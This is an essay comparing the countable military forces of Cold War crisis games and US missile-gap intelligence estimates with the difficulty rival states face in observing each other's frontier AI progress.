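# Observable military forces in Cold War crisis games and hidden progress in AI

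## Background: crisis games, military estimates and AI progress

In a Cold War crisis game, teams of officials, officers and academics played governments in an invented confrontation, usually between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argued over threats and counter-moves using a description of both sides' armed forces. Real governments worked from similar descriptions, which their intelligence agencies pieced together from photographs, intercepted signals and other sources. Several writers have since contrasted those forces with artificial intelligence (AI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A camera can find a missile silo, but much of a country's progress in AI sits in software, research results and models that nobody outside the developer has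 used. The argument is that if a rival cannot judge that progress, the next great-power crisis could be harder to stabilize than those in the games.

### How a crisis game worked

The format began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California funded by the US Air Force. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's early games, the institute's social scientists ran a political game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and their model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the State Department. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, credits the crisis version to the economist Thomas Schelling, who by this account thought existing war games included too little politics and existing political games too little about military force. Umpires in traditional war games worked out battles from prepared formulas, whereas those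 in crisis games relied on judgment, and players could threaten, bargain or do nothing. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, reported that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two of the RAND designers, defended the games as a way to teach, to find research problems and to try out a strategy before real events tested it.

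In the usual arrangement, as Jones describes it, one team, Blue, played the United States and another, Red, played its rival. A third group, Control, ran the game and played everyone else, including each government's subordinate agencies and intelligence service, as well as the forces of nature. Each team had its own room and worked best with three to fifteen people. Play began when Control gave each team a written scenario, set six months to two years in the future, and a "fact book" on the forces and organisations that the team and its opponents commanded. The teams then debated for three or four hours while the game clock was stopped. Each team wrote down its move as a set of orders, messages to other governments, and instructions for what to do if certain things happened. Control read the moves, decided their results, advanced the clock and wrote a new situation for each team. A game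 lasted three or four rounds.

If Blue puts its bombers on higher alert, Control must decide whether Red notices, how soon, and whether to describe the alert to Red as an exercise or as preparation for war. Jones wanted each team's paper to cover what its government would probably have known, so the two papers differed. The referees in RAND's political game could also leak part of a secret move or pass on false information. The format therefore allowed more uncertainty about a rival's actions than about its strength, which the fact book set before play began. Jones also warned against treating a game as a forecast, because its findings were only suggestions to check against other knowledge.

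### The forces and the estimates

The entries in such a fact book that bore most directly on a superpower crisis were missiles, bombers, divisions and alert levels. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles able to reach the other superpower, arrived in about half an hour and could not be recalled. Long-range bombers took hours and could turn back. Divisions, army formations of roughly ten to twenty thousand soldiers, determined what either side could seize or hold in Europe. Alert levels governed how soon any of these forces could act. The numbers of these forces changed over months or years, but an alert level could change within hours. The first American spy satellites dropped their film to earth in capsules, so a picture of an alert could be out of date before an analyst saw it.

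Governments had to estimate a rival's total forces because no photograph showed the total. In Washington the most authoritative kind of estimate was the National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, such as how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in two years' time. Clark, in *Notes on Estimating*, counted more than a thousand in the seventeen years after 1950. Kent (1975), who had chaired the board that drafted them, describes the process. The board scheduled the estimate and fixed its terms of reference, the agencies sent in contributions, and the drafters argued the text through with the agencies' representatives. The agency chiefs then cleared the final version. A chief who disagreed could record a formal dissent, but the findings were those of the Director of Central Intelligence, and the other chiefs could not outvote him.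 A post-mortem on the gaps in the evidence followed. The process took time. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, recalls that the September 1962 estimate on the Soviet arms build-up in Cuba moved faster than a routine estimate but far slower than a "crash" job.

A military estimate combines observations with inferences about what nobody has seen, such as sites under cloud or next year's factory output. When observations are few, the estimate rests mostly on inference. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) quotes a 1946 American report on Soviet forces whose drafters called such work educated guesswork at best. The "missile gap", the Soviet lead in ICBMs that many Americans feared in the late 1950s, was a misestimate made when the evidence was still poor.

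### What AI progress consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The physically bulkiest input is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. It requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and a lot of electricity. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, puts the compute behind the largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest in 2010. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and reasons, and a better algorithm can get the same result from less compute. Data are the examples and practice tasks that a model learns from. Staff matter because some of the know-how is in their heads. Internal models are those a developer has built and may be using but has not released. AI agents already do much of the engineering that goes into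 new AI systems, so a developer with a strong internal model may be progressing faster than its public products suggest.

Some of these ingredients are easier to observe than others. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) distinguishes compute, chips and data centres, which governments can hope to track, from new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Governments that track only the hardware might see a bid for dominance in chips stockpiled for an ordinary national cloud service, or miss a powerful new design altogether.

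### Observability and its four parts

Observability is how far a rival can detect a capability, count it, judge its quality and learn of it in time to respond. A government may be able to do some of these things but not others. The first American spy satellites, the Corona series, let analysts count Soviet missile sites, but analysts couldn't learn much about the missiles themselves until they had pictures from a sharper camera. The table compares three cases on all four parts of observability.

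| | Missile silo | Missile submarine on patrol | Unreleased AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Construction shows from orbit | The boat shows in the shipyard and in port, seldom at sea | The data centre shows, the model does not |
| Counting | Normally one missile to a silo | Hulls and launch tubes, while in port | No natural unit, since a developer can copy a model at will |
| Judging quality | Test flights reveal range, and accuracy less surely | Test flights help with the missile; the boat's quietness is harder to judge | Requires access to the model and enough compute to test it |
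| Timeliness | Months or years of warning during construction | Years of warning of a new boat, little of where it is | Possibly none before release, a leak or use |

The submarine is the awkward case for anyone who thinks that hiding a weapon must unsettle the rival. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, called American missile submarines extremely hard to find, first of all because the ocean is so big. Pruet and colleagues note that the deterrent value of such boats rests on exactly this. The rival knows roughly how many there are and what they carry. It does not know where they are, so it cannot count on destroying them all in a first strike, and it knows enough to be afraid of what would follow. (The hiding was also less complete than most analysts believed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* concludes that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles with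 real success.)

A rival may not even know that an unreleased model gives it something to fear. Pruet and colleagues write that advances inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They mean both the model and the discoveries an AI might make there, including discoveries about the adversary's own secrets. Quality is probably the hardest of the four parts to estimate. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can fail at a task with little compute and succeed with more, so the developer may not know what its own model can do. Theories of war usually start from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, but here the developer may lack that information too.

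Observability differs from transparency, which the observed side chooses. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. From 1960 American satellites photographed the Soviet installations anyway, which made the Soviet Union more observable even though it had not chosen to be more transparent.

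Common knowledge means that each side knows what the other knows, and knows that the other knows it. Satellites came close to providing it. As the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke explained for the Lowy Institute, a state planning a surprise attack is deterred in large part because it knows that the target is watching from orbit. By contrast, a state whose spies discover a secret flaw in its rival's defences cannot threaten to exploit the flaw without giving the rival a chance to fix it, so it is tempted to save the flaw for an attack. Under one AI proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter any bid for AI dominance by standing ready to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this readiness must be common knowledge, or else a rival could misread an act of sabotage and escalate needlessly.

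### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting more dangerous crises has four premises.

1. Cold War rivals could count each other's main forces well enough to steady a crisis.
2. Rivals cannot estimate each other's AI progress as well.
3. A hidden AI capability becomes known only when its owner uses it.
4. Such ignorance makes escalation more likely, or a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later (as opposed to forestalling an attack about to come).

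Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellites ended the scarcity of information that had made the early Cold War so tense, and quotes President Lyndon Johnson's boast that "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". The historian John Lewis Gaddis, quoted in E-International Relations, likewise thought that no earlier great powers had been able to assess each other so well. But most Russian archives on the subject are still closed, and Muszyński-Sulima's evidence is nearly all American, so it shows much more about what Washington learned about Moscow than the reverse.

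Masao Dahlgren, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued in Defense News' *How advanced technology is changing deterrence* (2022) that counting tank divisions or silos on satellite images might make an aggressor reconsider. But victory increasingly depends on code and data, which a government often cannot reveal without making them less effective, so Dahlgren expected more "wars of underestimation". He was writing about software that finds targets and connects forces, and Rendall and colleagues extended his argument to frontier AI in October 2026. They add that existing assessments of AI are imprecise and frequently wrong, so the two sides may disagree about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win.

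The third premise looks too strong. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, describe the unveiling of the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, which was released publicly when no crisis was under way, as a strategic shock to American policymakers. Using a capability may also fail to reveal it. For example, Rendall and colleagues imagine a government entering a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack has already compromised it.

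The fourth treats two dangers as one. A government that underrates its rival may stand firm, or attack, when it would otherwise have backed down. A government that fears its rival has a hidden lead may attack to stop that lead from growing. As AI Frontiers describes the second danger, waiting would bring better information but could mean permanent defeat if the fear is correct. Rendall and colleagues take this danger seriously but give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research.

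Ignorance can arguably also keep the peace, at least for a while. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) names three conditions, any one of which might let the United States develop superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power conflict. One is that the United States can mislead its adversaries about its progress. A rival that does not know it is about to fall hopelessly behind has less reason to attack.

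## How Cold War games set the rival's strength

The argument's first premise was that Cold War rivals could count each other's main forces. Players in a crisis game could do this because the designers supplied the figures. But official analysts sometimes used a high and a low figure for the same Soviet force, and in one RAND game the teams built up their forces during play with only limited intelligence. Designers recognised that they could choose how much to tell the players. McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a manual for students at the US Naval War College, listed the amount of intelligence among the ways to classify war games.

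### Three European crises at RAND

Averch and Lavin (1964) describe three games that RAND staff played for the US Air Force in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*. Each was set in an intense European crisis sometime between 1966 and 1969, which players could escalate to general nuclear war. Three or four people spent two to four weeks preparing and running each game. They wrote the scenario, drew the maps and compiled reference data on military resources. For the first game, these documents covered both NATO and Soviet forces, and two retired officers attended as consultants. A Blue player could look up Red's forces in northern Europe or ask about them.

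The designers left even less uncertainty about the nuclear balance, because they specified its consequences as well as each side's weapons. In all three games the balance was "by hypothesis, one of stable mutual deterrence". Either side could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, so players didn't have to work out whether a first strike might succeed or whether the other team believed it might. The local balance was just as clear but much less equal. Each crisis arose in a place that the United States had publicly promised to defend but where it was militarily weaker.

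William Jones designed the procedures, which changed from game to game as the staff corrected faults. In the North Flank Exercise, set in 1966, Blue played Norway as well as the United States. The two teams of five met on two successive afternoons. Each had about an hour in private to agree on contingency plans. Both then explained their plans in an open seminar, and Control ruled on what happened next. Players therefore knew the rival's contingency plans as well as its forces, which no government could expect. Averch and Lavin thought this spoiled the next round of supposedly secret planning. They also found an hour too short for five people to agree, and the game had no adequate way to represent diplomacy. Play drifted towards judging how well the forces would perform in battle, which had little effect on anyone's decisions.

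The Central Front Exercise ran over five consecutive mornings. The teams now worked in separate sessions, and each had a captain responsible for bringing it to a single decision. A member of Control sat with each team to record its arguments and speak for its allies. Teams could send each other messages, even by the "hot line", the teletype link between Washington and Moscow, but Control screened every message and could refuse to deliver it. Control also knew both sides' plans while it played every other country. Averch and Lavin concluded that Control tended to block sources of information that real governments would have had, so some of the teams' lasting misperceptions of each other "seem too artificial".

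For the South Flank Exercise, the designers spread play over two weeks. Blue and Red met on alternate mornings, so each could respond to the other's latest plans and had time to look things up. The designers also split Blue into two pairs, with the President and the Secretary of State outranking the Secretary of Defense and a military chief of staff. The pairs could communicate only through notes that Control screened or in formal meetings that Control monitored. Averch and Lavin liked this version best, but it caused a new problem. The military pair knew only what Control and the political pair told it about Red, and the political pair, which decided on war, could not get military facts quickly when it needed them, even though the figures existed.

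### What the players misread

With the forces settled, the players competed to show resolve. Blue cared less about the territory or legal rights in dispute than about showing that it trusted its own strength and would honour its commitments. It refused to negotiate until Red restored the earlier state of affairs. Red would typically have settled for small political gains, according to Averch and Lavin, yet it answered Blue's moves with moves of similar size.

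Blue's players disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted "continuous" escalation, taking the smallest possible step each time to test Red's intent at little risk and leave Red room to back down. Others objected that Red could predict small steps and, with its local advantage, match them. They wanted "quantum" jumps, large enough that Red could not calculate the risk of going on. In practice, Blue began with small steps. After Red matched a few of them, Blue decided that Red would match anything, stopped testing that belief, and jumped to a much higher level of violence.

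Red also made a mistake, failing to see that the only way out Blue could accept was a return to the earlier state of affairs. A diplomatic note sent without a military move tended to look weak to the team that received it, whether or not the sender was weak. Blue also tried acting slightly irrationally to make Red believe its threats of disproportionate force, but Red thought Blue was bluffing.

Knowing the nuclear balance made one of these problems worse. Averch and Lavin write that Blue struggled to convince Red that it would accept very heavy losses, partly because of strategic parity and partly because communications were restricted. If both teams know that a nuclear war would ruin them both, each has grounds to doubt the other's threat to start one. Good information about forces removed one cause of war, the hope of a successful first strike, but the teams could not learn each other's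 resolve from a reference document.

Averch and Lavin themselves doubted that such games could yield conclusions about real crises, and they blamed much of the escalation on the format. Real governments have ambassadors, private channels and agents they can disown, but the players could only send notes, which Control read first. Real governments can also often play for time, while teams that waited tended to lose their best options. Averch and Lavin could not find a historical crisis in which Moscow had persisted as long as Red did. But leaders misread their rivals' intentions in real crises too. Averch and Lavin quote what President Kennedy said of Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962: "he did not judge our intentions correctly".

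So the exercises give little support to the idea that countable forces are enough to steady a crisis. They also can't show that hidden forces would have made a crisis worse, because nobody replayed the same crisis with the forces concealed.

The balance of forces at the scene did change during play as reinforcements arrived. Blue's local weakness mattered less if it could bring in troops, aircraft and supplies quickly, and Averch and Lavin wrote that the games "consistently suggested" that political leaders would value this ability very highly. Whether a side's threat looked like a bluff might depend on the forces it could bring in. The other side could not have learned how soon more divisions could arrive by counting those already in place.

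### Why designers tried so few balances

Replaying each crisis with a stronger or weaker Red would have shown how much depended on Red's assumed strength, but a single game already took weeks of staff time. Large computer simulations had a similar problem. In *Games and Simulations*, a talk to military researchers, Dalkey (1964) explained that these simulations needed so many inputs that an analyst could examine only a tiny sample of the possible cases. Often the analyst could not tell whether the sample came anywhere near the cases that mattered most.

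Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND were building STROP, a war game that was much cruder than detailed models but could run a pair of strategies in a fraction of a second. An early test gave each side 160 strategies, which made about 25,000 pairs. The computer took two minutes to run every pair and eliminate the strategies that another strategy always equalled or beat. The detailed models could then check the remaining strategies.

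This test varied the plans for using the forces. A simpler example from Dalkey shows why planners wanted to compare plans and how much they had to know beforehand. In it, each side can aim mainly at the enemy's weapons or mainly at its cities and industry, and no attack on weapons can prevent a catastrophic reply.

| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | The two come out about even | Catastrophe for Blue, Red wins |
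| Blue attacks cities | Blue wins, catastrophe for Red | Catastrophe for both |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue faces catastrophe whatever it does and loses nothing by attacking cities too. Red can reason the same way, so both attack cities and are ruined. Dalkey noted that war games using the forces of 1964 tended to end in catastrophe for both sides. This might help deterrence, but it gave planners no guidance if deterrence failed.

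He solved this problem by changing what the players wanted. He assumed that each side has a critical level of damage, beyond which it has lost the war no matter what happens to the enemy. As its own damage approaches that level, it demands larger and larger enemy losses for each further loss of its own. When the two forces are equal, the calculation has a stable point at which each side assigns three-eighths of its effort to attacking the other's weapons. At that point, neither side suffers critical damage or can do better by changing only its own plan. Unequal forces also have a stable point if a weapon has some chance of destroying an enemy weapon.

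To find that point, a planner must know how many weapons each side has and how likely one is to destroy another. In the calculation, both sides have the same correct numbers. If Blue had a wrong figure for Red, it would divide its forces wrongly and learn of the mistake only in the war. Dalkey was cautious for a different reason, since he thought his account of what governments want from a nuclear war was probably a vast oversimplification.

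### High and low estimates of the Soviet force

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and highly secret staff under the National Security Council, treated the size of the Soviet force as uncertain. Its history appears in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), a collection of declassified reports. Each year the staff worked through a hypothetical nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union and reported the net result in people, weapons and industry lost. Nobody played a government, bargained or backed down. In the 1963 study, the analysts did not define the events that had brought both sides to high alert.

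The 1962 study covered two wars set in 1965. The analysts worked out each war twice, once with the intelligence agencies' upper figure for Soviet ICBMs and once with the lower, to see how the estimate affected the results. They concluded that in both wars the American strategic posture "would remain superior to that of the Soviet Union". Uncertainty about the number of Soviet missiles apparently did not change which side came out ahead.

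Coming out ahead is a coarse measure, though, when tens of millions of people die on both sides. The number of American dead is a better measure of what a president had to fear, and the best figures for it come from the following year's study. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), prepared for a National Security Council meeting, describes a war in each year from 1964 to 1968, once with the United States striking first and once with the Soviet Union striking first. This time the staff used a single estimate of Soviet forces for each year and extended the trend to 1968. But the number of Soviet weapons that arrive differs so much between the two versions of the 1964 war that comparing them gives a rough test of how much that number mattered. The table compares both versions with results from other years.

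| Study | Year of the war | Attack on the United States | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960 | Soviet attack, US air defences less ready | 85 million |
| 1957 | 1960 | Soviet attack, US air defences highly ready | 46 million |
| 1958 | 1961 | 553 weapons, 2,186 megatons | 50 million |
| 1961 | 1963 | Soviet surprise attack | 48 to 71 million killed outright |
| 1963 | 1964 | Soviet first strike, 409 weapons, 2,584 megatons | 93 million |
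| 1963 | 1964 | Soviet retaliation, 108 weapons, 662 megatons | 63 million |
| 1963 | 1968 | Soviet first strike | 134 million |

In a simulated 1964 war, striking first allowed the United States to cut the number of Soviet weapons arriving by almost three-quarters, but American deaths fell by only about a third. This was partly because the analysts had the Soviet Union aim all its retaliation at cities and industry, whereas in a Soviet first strike some weapons were aimed at American missiles and bases. The first bombs on the largest cities also probably caused most of the deaths, with each later bomb adding fewer. Comparisons between studies are rougher because the analysts changed their assumptions from year to year, but they also suggest that deaths depended on more than the size of the attack. The 662 megatons of the 1963 study killed more Americans than the 2,186 megatons of the 1958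 study. In the 1957 study, the readiness of American air defences changed the death toll by 39 million.

Once a rival can destroy most of a country's cities, another hundred missiles add little to the reasons for caution. An error in counting Soviet missiles would therefore have changed the expected death toll by a much smaller percentage than it changed the count. This made the nuclear balance easier to live with than the uncertain counts might suggest. It is much less clear whether AI has a similar threshold, past which a rival's extra progress hardly matters.

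The 1963 analysts also assumed that the United States would know the locations of at least 90 per cent of Soviet ICBM launch sites, which would have made the missiles about as observable as a major weapon could be. Even if the United States had used that knowledge to strike first in 1964, it would still have lost 63 million people. The Soviet Union also had bombers and submarines, which were not at those sites. By the National Security Archive's account, the study showed that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full exchange, and Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate". A year earlier, the subcommittee had judged the American posture superior.

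The single estimate behind these results had weaknesses. The analysts expected the number of Soviet weapons to stay almost level through 1968 as missiles replaced bombers, but they expected explosive power to rise steeply, partly because 100-megaton weapons would enter the arsenal from 1965. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) reported that growth in the ICBM force had paused after certain programmes ended in 1962 and 1963. In the later 1960s the Soviet Union built ICBMs much faster than American estimates had projected. A study with a high and a low figure at least showed readers that the number was uncertain, although the true number could still fall outside the range.

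Kennedy received the 1961 results on 20 July, during the Berlin crisis, when the American estimate of Soviet ICBMs was still much too high. After 1963 the subcommittee turned from studying a hypothetical war each year to studying crisis management, and in 1964 it examined a military crisis in Western Europe. It no longer existed by early 1965. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had argued for abolishing it on grounds of efficiency, though the National Security Archive notes that he had also disliked one of its reports.

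The subcommittee's wars did include hidden weapons. The 1957 study opened with smuggled nuclear devices exploding in New York and Washington. The explosions warned the American bomber force, which launched its alert aircraft and left the Soviet Union unable to deliver another nuclear attack. American intelligence thought such smuggling was possible, but more likely to supplement an ordinary attack than to be the main one.

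The 1963 staff returned to the idea in a side study of how an attacker might bypass missile defences at 23 cities. In the scenario, merchant ships under neutral flags lowered 100-megaton devices to the harbour bottoms of Boston, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, while 76 agents planted 34 smaller weapons in the other 19 cities. In both studies the analysts scripted the surprise themselves and could calculate the damage, but nobody had to decide how far to push a rival without knowing what it had hidden.

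### Forces built during play

In RAND's Strategy and Force Evaluation (SAFE) game, the players determined the rival's strength as they played. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, record that RAND ran it six times in 1962. The players planned American and Soviet forces over ten years of peacetime competition, choosing which weapons to develop and which to retire based on a given policy, a budget and limited intelligence. Because the Soviet side was still deciding what to build, the American side could not look up a fixed Soviet total in a fact book.

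The designers intended SAFE to orient planners and did not claim that it could forecast. Thirteen years later, Brown and Paxson compared its projected forces with those the two countries had built and gave four main reasons for the differences. First, governments had changed their policies in ways the players did not foresee. Second, unforeseen technology had appeared. Third, the game had offered too few weapons to choose from. Fourth, the players had scrapped old weapons and introduced new ones unrealistically fast, because the game left out normal delays and ignored the secondary jobs that ageing weapons could still do.

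A better game could correct the short menu and the missing delays, and Brown and Paxson proposed an improved version run partly by computer. Unforeseen technology is a harder problem, because a designer can give a range for how many missiles the Soviet Union will have but cannot put a weapon on the menu that nobody has thought of. A likely example is the missile with several separately aimed warheads, which entered American service in 1970, within the decade that SAFE covered. After that, counting silos was no longer enough to determine the number of warheads.

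SAFE resembles the problem of judging a rival's AI progress more closely than the crisis games do, because its players had to work out where a long programme of research and building was heading, with policy and money among their main clues. But the game had no role-playing or bureaucratic politics, so it offers no evidence on how worried officials behave when intelligence is thin. Brown and Paxson were also comparing projections with later history, and failing to foresee a weapon that does not yet exist is a different mistake from misjudging one that the rival already has and is hiding.

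### False beliefs in the games

The record of these games does not show any team acting on a false estimate of the rival's forces. Players in RAND's European exercises had reference data to consult. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's analysts chose their own figures and knew when they were using the high one. SAFE's limited intelligence left room for such a mistake, but Brown and Paxson do not include it among their main reasons for divergence. Referees in RAND's earlier political games could pass on false information, but the accounts of that practice concern a rival's moves rather than its forces. Goldhamer and Speier listed variations in form and content that any thorough study of the method ought to test, and a game in which Red was secretly stronger than Blue's briefing indicated would have been a natural addition.

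The designers of the RAND exercises had a reason to brief the Blue team accurately on its rival's forces. According to Averch and Lavin, one purpose of the exercises was to help the Air Force learn what forces a crisis would require. If Blue had lost because its briefing was wrong, the result would have shown little about whether it needed more aircraft.

The closest case is the South Flank Exercise, where both teams drew a wrong conclusion about a third country. Blue learned that the country had not answered a diplomatic note, and Red learned that it was wavering in its loyalties. Blue acted on its interpretation of the silence, taking steps it might otherwise have avoided. Red told Control it would accept Blue's terms. A settlement would have ended the exercise, so Control changed the country's behaviour to keep the crisis going. Averch and Lavin point out that the teams' inferences were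 wrong only because of what Control did afterwards.

This was a single incident, and the umpires caused it, so it is weak evidence. The mistake pushed Red towards conceding, whereas the usual worry is that a misestimate leads to war. The effect depended on whether the false belief made Red feel weaker or stronger. To learn what a wrong estimate of military strength does, Control would have had to give Blue and Red different figures for Red's forces and leave both in place until somebody acted on them. Some recent games have come closer to this with hidden capabilities.

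## The missile gap and other errors about forces that could be seen

Between 1957 and 1961 the American government planned its forces, went through a presidential election and entered a crisis over Berlin with a badly wrong figure for Soviet missiles. RAND's designers never put a Blue team in that position. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four. Each launcher was a large installation beside a railway line and took well over a year to build, so the agencies were wrong about a force that a camera flown overhead could find.

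### The bomber gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show watched 28 new Bison bombers fly past in three formations. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and in 1956 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the attachés had apparently seen the same ten aircraft fly past more than once. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that nobody has confirmed this. CIA economists exposed the overestimate by reading tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. The numbers ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, so the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The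 Soviet Union built fewer than 100.

### Five hundred missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts could now explain the missing bombers by saying that Moscow had decided to build missiles instead. American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit the important targets, and Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence kept that number and applied it to missiles. Analysts, including the CIA economists who had just disproved the bomber forecast, assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to hit those targets as soon as it could.

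In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the agencies expected the first ten Soviet prototype missiles to be ready for use within about eighteen months, 100 one year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. A briefing paper, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 and attributed the new forecast to the impressive Soviet tests.

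In August 1958 US intelligence agencies moved their forecast of the first ten Soviet ICBMs to 1959 and of 500 to 1961 or 1962. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which contains this estimate, admits that the agencies had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. A footnote explains that they chose the quantities of 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do, and were not estimating how many missiles Moscow wanted or had.

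That footnote received little attention in the public debate. In the same month, Kennedy (1958) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* of a "gap" that would be most critical from 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union. But he argued that because it would not strike first, its ability to use them would depend partly on how much a Soviet attack could destroy.

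The best evidence came from the Soviet test range, which American radar and other sensors could monitor. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for the company that built the American Atlas missile, told the Director of Central Intelligence, Allen Dulles, that this must be wrong. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles, it must have fired many more than six. An interagency committee looked for more tests and found none. Lanphier's reasoning was sound, but it also implied that if there had been only six tests, the forecast was wrong. According to Kaplan, Dulles and his staff took months to accept this because they could not tell how long to wait for something to happen before concluding that it wouldn't.

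In August 1959 Dulles asked a panel of American missile experts to judge the Soviet missile programme. At their previous meeting they had expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but the Soviet Union had carried out 15. They concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, although the agencies had earlier suspected a crash effort. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, CIA analysts whose history of the episode Bird and Bird also reprint, call this a sharp turn. The panel's conclusion shaped the estimate of February 1960, which was also the first to measure the force in launchers, since a missile in a warehouse could not take part in a surprise attack.

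Dulles had to defend the new figures at a hostile Senate hearing. A week earlier, the Secretary of Defense had explained that the agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviet Union could build to estimating what it intended to build. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, wanted to know why they had changed the basis of their estimates. The change made sense, but it came from an administration that had good reason to want a lower estimate of the threat in an election year.

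Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimates, acknowledged their weakness in a briefing note of February 1961, which survives with the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He was confident about the missile's range, design and likely accuracy because this information came from the tests. But the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He wrote that the agencies "do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers", because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

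All the forecasts in the table are for mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from a May 1961 CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

| Date of estimate | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500 missiles, as a measure of capacity | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Low end of the range |
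| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented, expecting faster growth | Agreed figure |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The disagreement was wider for later years. In August 1960 the CIA expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The later count for that date was 91.

### What the missing sites meant

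By the spring of 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only one, the test range itself. In June 1961 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) set out at length the agencies' conclusions about what this proved.

Army and Navy intelligence thought the absence of known launch sites was evidence that the Soviet Union had built few. The Soviet missile was about twice the size of an Atlas, depended on railways, and burned fuel that crews could not store inside it. Building launchers for it was a major undertaking, and the two services believed the United States would have noticed any substantial programme.

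Air Force intelligence drew the opposite conclusion from the same photographs. Moscow was obsessively secretive and American coverage was thin, so the analysts expected to find only a small part of what was there. They already had what they considered reasonably good evidence for six areas and were studying about twenty more. They wrote that if some of these turned out to be innocent, others would undoubtedly replace them. It is hard to see what photograph could have changed their minds. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further and told visitors that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

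State Department intelligence objected to the question. It thought the Soviets most likely had 75 to 125 launchers, but it also wanted to tell policymakers the largest number that the evidence could not rule out, which was 200. This was reasonable, because a president deciding how much risk to run needs to know the worst case as well as the likely one. However, the worst case was large mainly because the evidence was poor.

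The agreed figure of 50 to 100 launchers was mostly an allowance for what the agencies had not seen. They had fairly good evidence for two to four sites and thought that a site typically had four or six launchers, which gives a total of 8 to 24, close to the figure they would adopt in September. They reached the higher range by adding what they thought their coverage had probably missed and drawing on a general sense of the programme's tempo.

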